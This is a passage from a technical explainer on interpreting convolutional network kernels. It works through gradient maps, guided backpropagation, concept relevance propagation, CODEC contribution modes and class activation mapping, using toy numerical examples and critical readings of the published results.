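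Even a good overlap doesn't establish which feature a kernel detects. People labelled one AlexNet kernel "windows", while the program labelled it "chequered". Both labels may fit the same pixels, and the IoU can't show whether the kernel's activation depends on the glass or only on the grid. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that the overlap doesn't reveal whether removing the kernel would affect how the network handles the concept.

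### Following the activation back to the pixels

A gradient map traces a kernel's response back to the image's pixels through the network's weights. Computing it requires the network, one image, and a single number to explain, usually the value of one cell in the kernel's feature map or the sum of all its cells. The calculation uses the same backward pass as measuring effective receptive fields, but for one image and one kernel, without averaging.

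Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, writes that such maps are usually displayed by taking the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour channels. She notes that the maps are often very noisy.

A gradient shows how the activation would respond to a small change in a pixel, which may differ from how much that pixel contributed. The 2 × 2 kernel from the first section, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), gave an activation of 3 on the patch with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The gradients for the four pixels are the kernel's weights. The bottom-right pixel has the value 3 and contributes most of the activation, and its gradient is 1. The top-right pixel's gradient of −1 is equally large in absolute value, although the pixel is 0 and contributes nothing. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel's value corrects this, because it recovers the products that the kernel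 summed.

Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, produce cleaner maps by changing how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. The plain gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, ignores the forward input and passes the gradient only if the gradient itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both the forward input and the gradient to be positive. The table applies these rules, as given in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), to the four combinations of signs.

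| ReLU's forward input | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had built networks that replace max-pooling with ordinary convolutions at a stride of 2, and wanted a version of deconvolution that would work on more kinds of network.

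The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives relatively high resolution as the main strength of both methods. It also says that both, like the plain gradient, can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. Saturation causes this, as it did for the kernel rankings.

Discarding negative gradients can also give a nonzero score to a pixel whose effects on the kernel cancel out. Suppose a pixel affects a kernel through two active ReLUs, feeding each with a weight of 1, and the gradients arriving at them are 3 and −3. A small change to the pixel doesn't change the activation, but guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives the pixel a score of 3.

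### Why guided backpropagation looks so clear

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed that a sharp map can be mostly a copy of the input image. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. With enough kernels, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever output it is supposed to explain.

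A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows why. Let the layer have four kernels with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two give a positive weighted sum on this patch, so only they pass through the ReLU. Their weights add up to (2, 0), which is twice the patch. The kernels that respond to a patch have weights that resemble it, and the parts that don't match the patch tend to cancel when the weights are added.

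The plain gradient multiplies each active kernel's weights by the output layer's weight for that kernel, then adds the results. If the output weights are 1 and −1, the sum is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the kernels with negative output weights, so each remaining kernel moves the sum towards the patch's direction. With many kernels, the sum is close to a multiple of the patch.

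Deconvolution also drops the negative output weights, but it includes kernels that didn't respond to the patch, so in this network it produces noise. Adding a max-pooling layer largely excludes those kernels, because max-pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest activation in each window, which is nearly always positive. Deconvolution then starts to copy the image too. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat, using 256 random kernels. Guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, while deconvolution gave noise until they added a max-pooling layer.

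In a trained network the copy is only partial, because trained kernels respond to only some patches. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so plain areas drop out. The remaining picture still depends little on which class the map is computed for. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16 to compute maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with either of the other methods. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the other two hardly changed.

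These experiments tested explanations of class logits, and a hidden kernel may behave differently. The proof extends to a second-layer kernel with random weights, because the kernel's value before its ReLU is also a weighted sum of first-layer activations. For such a kernel, guided backpropagation would copy whatever lies inside its receptive field. Training gives kernels weights that favour particular inputs, so their maps should differ more than the proof suggests. But a guided backpropagation map may still show an ear mainly because the photograph has one there.

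### Removing everything else from the image

A kernel that activates on an orange, furry ear might be responding to the colour, the fur or the outline, and a map that correctly marks the ear doesn't show which. *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate these features by changing the image itself. The method searches for an image that gives the chosen kernel the same feature map as the original image while activating every other kernel in the layer as little as possible. The assumption is that each irrelevant feature activates at least one of those other kernels, so suppressing them should remove it.

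The inputs are the network, the photograph *X* and the number *k* of the chosen kernel. With hats for the modified image and its feature maps, gradient descent on the pixels minimises

$$\frac{\lVert\hat A_k-A_k\rVert_2}{WH\,\lVert A_k\rVert_2}+\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq k}\lVert\hat A_j\rVert_1}{WH\sum_{j\neq k}\lVert A_j\rVert_1}+\beta\,\frac{\lVert\hat X\rVert_1}{W_0H_0}$$

Here *A* is a feature map of width *W* and height *H*, *W*₀ and *H*₀ are the image's width and height, ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term preserves the kernel's response, the second suppresses the other kernels, and the third removes faint noise that the first two miss because the network filters it out. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. The output is an image that should contain only what the kernel responds to.

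Zhuang and colleagues compared it with guided backpropagation, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an activation back by dividing it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. They fed each method's result into VGG-16 as an input image and checked whether it reproduced the chosen kernel's original feature map. They tested four random kernels from the last convolutional layer of each block, with 180 images per kernel. The table gives the structural similarity between the original and new feature maps, which is 1 for identical maps.

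| Block | Guided backpropagation | Deconvolution | LRP | Kernel suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The new method also activated the other kernels less than the older methods did in every block except the first, where LRP did better. In the fourth block, the other kernels' mean squared activation was 0.07 with the new method and between 1.02 and 2.10 with the older ones.

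The comparison strongly favours kernel suppression, because it optimises for almost exactly what the test measures. The older methods produce maps of influence, which were not meant to be used as photographs. Their low scores still show that the picture in such a map is usually not enough to reproduce the response.

The suppression term isolates the feature. When Zhuang and colleagues left it out, the similarity rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89, but the other kernels' mean squared activation rose from 0.25 to 2.66.

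Their most interesting case is a pair of kernels with almost the same feature map for one photograph. Enlarging those maps would give both kernels the same region, and the three older methods also produced similar pictures for the two. Kernel suppression produced two images with different colours. Each kernel's colour stayed consistent across other photographs and an artificial image containing a wide range of colours. This is good evidence that the kernels respond to different colours, although recolouring the region and measuring both activations would test it more directly.

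The method has trouble with kernels that respond to nearly the same thing. Kernels 3 and 4 in the four-kernel network always have identical feature maps, so no image can preserve one and suppress the other. The search could only find a compromise between the first two terms.

Visibly different images can also give almost the same feature map, as Zhuang and colleagues found by changing the weight β. An image found this way shows one set of features that is enough to produce the response, but the kernel may not need all of them, and the photograph may have produced the response with different ones.

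### Exaggerating what the kernel responds to

Feature accentuation takes the opposite approach and strengthens the response. It builds on feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a kernel's activation is as high as possible. The resulting picture may have little to do with why the kernel responded to a particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from the photograph instead and maximise

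$$f(\tau(X))-\lambda\,\lVert h(\tau(X))-h(\tau(X_0))\rVert$$

where *X*₀ is the photograph, *X* is the changing image, *f* is the activation to increase, *h* gives the activations of a chosen layer, and λ sets how strongly the method holds the image to the original. The transformation τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. Averaging over 16 such transformations at each step discourages changes that work only at one exact position.

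If λ is zero, new patterns spread across the whole image, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. Measuring the difference in pixels allows only faint patterns across the whole image, while measuring it in a late layer allows new details to appear. Measuring it in early layers worked best, concentrating the changes on details that were already there.

The changes don't always show what the network detected in the original photograph. Hamblin and colleagues altered a photograph of an iguana to increase the logit for "school bus", one of the classes the photograph most inhibited. The method added bus-like features, though the network had detected none in the original. The method can also miss features that do activate a kernel, because a photograph that already activates it as strongly as any nearby image will hardly change.

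To guard against this, they mask the result with an attribution map from any other method, so that changes show only where the original photograph affected the activation. They scale the map using values from many photographs, because scaling each map by its own maximum would make a trivial influence in one image look as bright as a strong one in another. The dataset-wide threshold in *Network Dissection* avoids the same problem. The mask reintroduces the weaknesses of whichever attribution method produced it.

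Hamblin and colleagues also checked whether the network processes accentuated images normally. They correlated the hidden activations for accentuated images with those for real photographs of the same class. The correlations were slightly higher on average than those between the real photographs, while ordinary feature visualizations had much lower correlations. This makes it less likely that accentuation raises the score by activating the network in ways that photographs never do, but the test used class logits, so it is weaker evidence for individual kernels.

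### Naming what each filter responds to

What activates a kernel can be hard to name even when a picture shows it clearly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Labeling each one "floppy ear" loses those differences.

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) scores each filter on every concept in a list, instead of giving the filter a single name. It first uses an earlier technique to produce a "learning image" for each filter, an image-sized picture of the patterns the filter has captured. It blends this picture with the input image and runs the result through the network. It then divides the final feature maps into patches, compares each patch with a learned vector for every concept, and turns the comparisons into shares that add up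 to 1. Averaging each concept's shares over the patches gives the filter's concept scores for that image.

Mu and colleagues had to label their own two datasets, one of handwritten digits with 21 concepts, from strokes to whole digits, and one of ten kinds of animal with 49 concepts. Their networks are small, with three and five convolutional layers. The scores followed a plausible pattern: they were spread over many simple concepts in the first layer and concentrated on concepts such as "has digit 7" in the last.

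The scores describe the filter only indirectly, because the whole network processes the blended image before it is compared with the concepts. A first-layer kernel in these networks covers 3 × 3 pixels and can't detect a digit, even if it scores high for "has digit 7". The concepts' shares must also add up to 1, so some concepts score well even if the filter responds to nothing on the list. When Mu and colleagues brightened the corner of a 7, the scores for "has cornered shape" and "has digit 7" rose, and when they masked a seal, the score for "is seal" fell. These checks support the scores for whole images more than those for single filters.

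Mu and colleagues also tested whether the named responses matter to the output, which the other methods do not do. They looked for pairs of filters in neighbouring layers whose concept scores rose and fell together across images, then set the weights connecting those filters to zero. On the digits, where the task was to tell odd from even, removing about 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy to around 50%, which is chance. Removing nearly 95% of the connections that did not link such pairs left accuracy at around 60%.

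When the task was to tell carnivores from herbivores, removing the linked connections reduced accuracy to as low as 40%. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign of damaged reasoning because it is worse than guessing. But the two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that always chose the smaller class would also score 40%.

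## Finding the pixels that affect the output through one kernel

An activation attribution map shows only how pixels affect a kernel's activation, so it can be brightest over pixels that have no effect on the prediction. A contribution map shows which pixels raise or lower the target score through one kernel or a chosen group of kernels.

### Multiplying two effects

The chain rule multiplies a pixel's effect on each cell of the kernel's feature map by that cell's effect on the score, and adds up the products. Weighting the sum by the pixel's value gives the contribution of pixel *i* through kernel *k*:

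$$C_k(i)=x_i\sum_{p}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k(p)}\,\frac{\partial a_k(p)}{\partial x_i}$$

where *x* is the pixel's value, *S* is the target score and *p* runs over the cells of the feature map.

Kernel 2 in the four-kernel network had the feature map [2 0; 0 5], and the score included 2 × the map's top-left cell. Suppose the kernel's weights have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) and its bias is −1. If the top-left quarter of the image has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), the products of pixels and weights sum to 3 and the activation is 2. If the bottom-right quarter has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 4), the products sum to 6 and the activation is 5. Only four pixels in these quarters have both a nonzero value and a nonzero weight.

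| Pixel | Value | Effect on its cell, per unit | Effect of that cell on the score, per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left quarter, upper left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top-left quarter, lower right | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom-right quarter, upper left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom-right quarter, lower right | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contribution map is zero in the bottom-right quarter, where the kernel is most active. In this example, each pixel belongs to only one cell's receptive field. In a real network the fields overlap, so a pixel can raise the score through one cell and lower it through another, and the map shows the net effect.

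To compute the map, a program backpropagates from the score to the kernel's layer, sets the gradients of the layer's other kernels to zero, and continues to the pixels. If no skip connection bypasses the layer, the maps of all its kernels add up to the ordinary map of gradient times pixel value for the whole score.

Weighting by the pixel's value can hide pixels that affect the output. Image classifiers usually receive pixels with the average colour subtracted, so a value of zero means the average colour, not black. A pixel of exactly that colour gets a contribution of zero, even if the kernel responds to a grey patch there and would respond less to a white one. Changing the baseline doesn't solve this, because the map then misses pixels that match the new baseline.

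### Why the total may not match

The contributions in the table add up to 6, but activation times gradient gives kernel 2 a score of 4. The difference of −2 is the kernel's bias of −1 multiplied by the gradient of 2.

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel doubles every activation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this property to prove that the pixel values times their gradients add up to the output. If the network has biases, the sum must also include each bias times its gradient. For kernel *k* this gives

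$$T_k=\sum_i C_k(i)+\sum_{p}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k(p)}\sum_b b\,\frac{\partial a_k(p)}{\partial b}$$

where *T* is activation times gradient and *b* runs over the kernel's own bias and every bias in the layers below it. The map's total therefore matches activation times gradient only if the bias terms are absent, cancel out, or appear separately in the sum.

The constant part of batch normalization's output, β − γμ/σ, acts as an implicit bias, where γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so the gap could be large in a network like ResNet-50.

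The identity is exact. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked it numerically for a whole network's output and found errors of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Dropout has to be off, because otherwise each pass zeroes different units. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applies the same accounting to VGG-16's "gazelle" score, splitting it at each layer into a part from the activations and a part from the biases. Splits closer to the pixels have to include biases from more layers.

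Srinivas and Fleuret keep the bias terms as maps. In a convolutional layer, a kernel's bias terms form a grid like its feature map, which can be enlarged to the size of the image. But their practical version, FullGrad, takes absolute values and rescales each grid before adding them, so the total no longer matches the network's output. It also leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes.

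Melander and colleagues derive another correction, which replaces the effect of a pixel on a cell with its average as the image changes from a baseline to the photograph. In the example, when the pixels have reached a fraction α of their final values, the top-left sum is 3α − 1. The kernel is therefore off for the first third of the path, and the average effects are two thirds of the weights. The contributions fall from 2 and 4 to 4/3 and 8/3, which add up to 4. (With a baseline that activates the kernel, the total is the gradient times the change in activation.)

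Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no map of the pixels alone can account for the whole output and also depend only on how the network behaves near the image. In their example, a function equals *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when neither input is above 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are. At (1.5, 1.5), the function is three times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂, but integrated gradients from zero attribute 2.5 to *x*₁ and 3.5 to *x*₂. A map with an exact total can likewise include an effect that a pixel had only earlier on the integration path.

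### Scoring one cell at a time

In *Design of Kernels in Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Sun, Ozay and Okatani (2015) use an earlier method to link pixels to the score through hidden cells. They keep one cell of one feature map at its normal value, set every other cell in the layer to zero, and run the remaining layers to get the score for the correct class. They repeat this for every cell, choose the cells with the highest scores, pass each score back to the pixels, and add up the absolute values of the resulting maps. Their pictures use the top 40 cells of the last max-pooling layer, regardless of which kernels they belong to. Choosing cells from a single feature map would give a map for one kernel.

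In the toy network, kernel 2's top-left cell scores 4 and its more active bottom-right cell scores 0. The top-right cells of kernels 3 and 4 score 3 each, so this method finds the redundant pair that single ablation misses. However, if the output used the smaller of those two cells instead of the larger, each would score 0 on its own. A layer with only one active cell is also unlike anything that occurs in training, and the absolute values don't show whether a pixel raises or lowers the output.

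Sun and colleagues used their maps to choose which parts of 1,249 correctly classified ImageNet photographs to cover. They placed discs with a radius of 5 pixels over the 1 to 10% of pixels that contributed most within the chosen cells' receptive fields. Black discs based on the top cell lowered their standard network's accuracy to 58.8%, and discs based on the top five cells lowered it to 34.6%. They did not include discs at random positions because they wanted to compare kernel shapes, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss depended on which pixels the discs covered.

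### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), makes a contribution map by dividing up the score instead of multiplying gradients. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.

1. Run the image through the network and give the chosen class a relevance equal to its output. Give every other class a relevance of zero.
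2. Pass the relevance of each cell *j* down to its inputs *i*, in proportion to the products *z* of activation and weight that the cell summed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

3. At the chosen kernel's layer, set the relevance of every other channel to zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels. The result is the kernel's conditional heat map.

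The shares a cell gives to its inputs add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (the conservation rule). The total relevance in the kernel's feature map therefore equals the total in its heat map. To rank the channels in a layer, Achtibat and colleagues add up each channel's relevance over all positions before step 3.

In the toy network, kernel 2's top-left cell has a relevance of 4. The cell summed two products, 1 and 2, so the two pixels get 4/3 and 8/3, the same as in the corrected gradient map. Including the bias of −1 in the denominator changes it from 3 to 2, so the pixels get 2 and 4, as in the uncorrected map. In a ReLU network, including the biases this way always gives the same result as multiplying gradients by pixel values.

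The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative products nearly cancel. If a cell sums 5 and −4.9, a relevance of 1 becomes 50 for one input and −49 for the other. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use modified rules that vary across the network. The maps depend on which rules are used, and some common rules conserve relevance only approximately.

Step 3 can also keep several channels or act in several layers. If it keeps two channels in one layer, the map includes relevance that passes through either, whereas keeping one channel in each of two layers restricts the map to relevance that passes through both. One can also stop at the layer below the kernel and rank its channels by how much of the kernel's relevance they receive. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a VGG-16 kernel that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" passed relevance to lower kernels for horizontal wood and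 colourful feathers.

The brightest spot in an ordinary heat map may not mark the most influential kernel. In a photograph of a dog, the combined map for the class was brightest around the eye, but the kernel for fur had more total relevance than the one for eyes. The fur kernel's relevance was spread over much of the body, while the eye kernel's was concentrated in a few pixels. For a northern flicker, a bird, the combined map also emphasised the head, but the most relevant kernel responded to the dotted texture of the torso.

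Achtibat and colleagues divide a photograph into regions, add up each channel's relevance within each region, and colour the region by its most relevant channel. In the flicker's tail, a kernel that responds to red spots was the second most relevant because the tail feathers have a red stripe.

The difference between activity and influence shows most clearly in four kernels in a late layer of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. In photographs of a remote control and a laptop, the kernels' activation maps were partly similar. But the relevance maps for "remote control" were positive for the two kernels that prefer round buttons and negative for one that prefers keyboard layouts. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth kernel had little relevance for either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". The signs come from the relevance rule, so removing the keyboard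 kernel and checking whether the remote-control score rises would test its influence more directly.

Achtibat and colleagues did use ablation in another case. In a photograph of a safe, the heat map highlighted a watermark, so they ranked the kernels by their relevance within that region. The images that most activated the top kernels suggested that these kernels responded to white strokes, but the images in which the kernels had the most relevance suggested that they responded to written characters. Zeroing the 20 highest-ranked kernels one after another showed that they helped the prediction but were not decisive.

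One of these kernels was also relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose ImageNet photographs often carry similar watermarks. But the same kernel was relevant for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions.

They also tested whether the explanations help people. They trained one VGG-16 to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked online participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table gives the results for three of the groups.

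| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a class heat map from a late layer | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients on the pixels | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The people who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence. The CRP group answered most accurately, though participants rated CRP the least clear. The test has a known right answer, which is rare in this field, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because only the CRP group also saw example images for each kernel.

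*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) extends the method to networks that outline objects or find them in a scene. The masking works the same way but starts from a different output.

### Turning the maps into text

A person normally has to look at the example images and name each kernel. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and writes text. For each of the five kernels that CRP ranks highest in a VGG-16 prediction, GPT-4o first names the pattern shared by the kernel's example images. It then uses this name, the original photograph, and the kernel's heat map and relevance to explain how the pattern relates to the prediction. Finally, it combines the five explanations into a summary without seeing the images again.

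For a lizard that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributed 40.62% to "lizards", 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to scaly texture and 8.14% to circular holes, which it matched to the lizard's eye. These percentages add up to exactly 100, although VGG-16's convolutional layers have up to 512 kernels each. They must therefore be shares of the top five kernels' relevance rather than of the whole prediction, which a reader of the summary would not know.

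The explanations also include claims that CRP didn't measure. A kernel whose example images showed parallel wooden sticks was relevant on the French fries in a photograph of a cheeseburger. GPT-4o explained that fries often accompany cheeseburgers and so support the prediction. This is plausible, but CRP shows only that the region had positive relevance through that kernel. The instructions also tell GPT-4o to look for things that often occur together when the named pattern is missing from the image, which makes it easier to come up with an explanation for any kernel. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the texts for eight images. These ratings can show whether the texts are helpful and fit the maps, but not whether they describe the network correctly.

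### Grouping kernels by contribution

Kernels rarely act alone, so mapping each one separately can miss how they combine. Melander and colleagues introduced CODEC (contribution decomposition) in March 2026 to find groups of kernels that contribute together across many images.

The method starts by applying integrated gradients to the hidden layers, using the winning class's logit as the target score. Melander and colleagues summed the contributions over each channel's positions for 16 blocks of ResNet-50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

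To measure how unevenly contributions are spread over the channels, they use the Hoyer index:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where *c* is the list of *n* contributions. The index is 0 if they are all equal in size and 1 if only one channel contributes. In the toy network, the contributions 1.2, 4, 3 and 0 give 0.41, while the summed activations 12, 7, 3 and 3 give 0.28. In ResNet-50, contributions were also sparser than activations at every layer, and their sparsity increased with depth. Part of this probably follows from the arithmetic, since multiplying activations by gradients of very different sizes tends to make the results more uneven.

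Melander and colleagues also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This correlation faded deeper in the network, where a channel's contributions were more likely to be mostly positive or mostly negative. They suggest that early channels need both signs to cancel the strong similarity between neighbouring edges and textures.

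A sparse autoencoder then finds the groups. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time. Its input is the list *c* of channel contributions for one image, with the negative ones removed. An encoder converts the list into a loading for each pattern and sets loadings below 0.9 to zero. Multiplying the loadings *z* by a table *D* of nonnegative weights rebuilds the list, and training minimises

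$$\lVert c-Dz\rVert_2^2$$

plus a small penalty that favours sparse patterns. Each column of *D* is a mode, a weighted group of channels. Melander and colleagues used three times as many modes as channels, and on average the rebuilt contributions accounted for 85% of the variance.

The autoencoder received no class labels, but some modes were active mostly on one class. In the middle layers, these modes matched classes better than single channels or modes learned from activations did. Contributions have an advantage over activations in this comparison because they use gradients of the target score. When ResNet-50 recognises a panda, that score is the panda logit, so the gradients already contain information about the predicted class, whereas middle-layer activations are computed before the network makes its prediction.

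### Testing the groups by ablation

The ablations are stronger evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode that best matched it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. They also tested the network with only those channels. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only a selected set of channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else.

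Across ImageNet's classes, modes learned from contributions identified such channels more reliably than modes learned from activations, and fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing a class. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. The approach also worked for dogs as a broader category. When the channels of all modes that matched dogs were removed in blocks 12 to 15, the network no longer recognized dogs, but other classes were largely unaffected.

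Contributions are estimates of an effect, so Melander and colleagues go too far in describing them as a direct causal measure. A gradient does describe an intervention: it gives the effect of a small change to one activation while the rest of its layer stays fixed. A contribution extends this to a large change, and the result depends on a path and a baseline. In the toy network, integrated gradients assigns kernel 3 a contribution of 3, but removing kernel 3 alone changes nothing. The ablations are the interventions that support these estimates.

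That support applies to groups of channels, not to every individual contribution. It also doesn't show how much the autoencoder adds, because the comparison was with modes learned from activations. Simply removing the channels with the highest average contribution to the class might work nearly as well. Melander and colleagues also drew their test images from the 50,000 they had used to find the modes, but the effects are probably too large to be explained by this overlap.

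Experiments on a transformer give further evidence that a channel's activity can differ from its influence on the output. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ViT-B, an image classifier that splits images into patches and uses attention instead of convolutions. In its main stream of features, modes learned from activations matched classes better than modes learned from contributions. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels of these activation modes harmed other classes more than the class they matched. Removing the channels of contribution modes mainly harmed the intended class. So even a close match with a class is poor evidence that a group of channels supports that class.

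### Mapping a group back to the image

To make the pictures, Melander and colleagues added up the contribution maps of a mode's most heavily weighted channels. They showed two modes from the seventh layer of ResNet-50 that matched the violin class, each on photographs from four classes. The maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, and each mode highlighted similar features across classes. This suggests that "violin" modes detect parts of the instrument and also things that often appear with it. The evidence is visual, since the ablations tested the channels and not the highlighted pixels.

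Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients to find CODEC's modes but drew the maps by multiplying gradients by pixel values, which needs less computation. The maps therefore don't show exactly the contributions used to find the modes. In the main text, they state that a map's total equals the mode's contribution. They clarify in the supplement that this is true by definition if the contribution is computed the same way as the map, but doesn't generally hold for the integrated gradients used to find the modes.

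The target score also changed from the winning logit to the class's probability. A class's probability rises when its own logit rises or when other classes' logits fall, so the map includes pixels that lower those logits.

The display removes more information. It leaves out negative contributions, averages the colour channels, smooths the result and scales it to the range 0 to 1. It then multiplies every value by 7 and caps the results at 1, so a pixel with one seventh of the largest contribution looks as bright as the pixel with the largest.

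Melander and colleagues acknowledge that they limited some ResNet-50 analyses to particular blocks, and suggest that future work could include the negative contributions they left out of the modes. They also say that summing contributions over patches may not suit transformers, where ablation worked less well than in ResNet-50. For language models, they have tested only how long the contributions take to compute.

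Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to small convolutional networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. These networks have eight channels in each of their first two layers, and earlier work had linked their hidden units to recordings from real retinal neurons. The target score was how unexpected the cells' combined response was. Different modes drove the cells at different times, and the visual pattern a cell was most sensitive to depended on which modes were active together. The researchers treat the modes as hypotheses about which real neurons act together, which experiments on the retina could test.

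## Heat maps that combine many kernels

Papers on image classifiers usually show one heat map per image, combining all the feature maps of a layer, and rarely show a separate map for each kernel. The heat map is normally a weighted sum of these feature maps, and methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each kernel's activations.

### Adding up squared activations

The simplest method treats all kernels alike. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, compute an "attention map" by raising the absolute value of each activation to a power *p* and adding up the results at each position:

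$$Q(x,y)=\sum_k |a_k(x,y)|^p$$

With *p* = 2, this is the sum of squared activations. All kernels are weighted equally, but squaring favours strong responses, so an activation of 6 counts nine times as much as an activation of 2. The method assumes that the size of an activation indicates its importance, as Zagoruyko and Komodakis acknowledge.

In the four-kernel network, the squares add up to [4 18; 36 61]. The top-left quarter of the image contributes 4 of the score's 8.2, yet it is the darkest part of the map. The formula also doesn't depend on the class, so the map would be the same for the network's second class, even though that class's logit comes entirely from the bottom right.

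Attention maps follow objects fairly well. In a face-recognition network, Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that the middle layers were most active around the eyes, nose and lips, and the top layers over the whole face. They mainly used the maps to train a small "student" network, penalising it when its maps differed from those of a larger "teacher". On CIFAR-10, this reduced one student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%, while copying the teacher's full activations reduced it only to 8.51%. The maps therefore contain information that helps a student learn, but this doesn't show that the bright positions caused the teacher's predictions.

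### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) weights each kernel by its effect on a chosen class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks that end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, followed by one linear layer. If each map has *Z* positions, the logit of class *c* is

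$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,a_k(x,y)$$

where *M* is the class activation map. The weight *w* is the amount by which the logit rises when the kernel's mean activation rises by 1, and it can be negative. Changing the order of the two sums splits the logit exactly among the positions, apart from the linear layer's bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was brightest over the round upper part and the map for "palace" over the flat lower part.

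The main drawback is that many networks of the time did not end this way. To use CAM on VGG and AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final fully connected layers with an extra convolution, pooling and one linear layer, then retrained. VGG's error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

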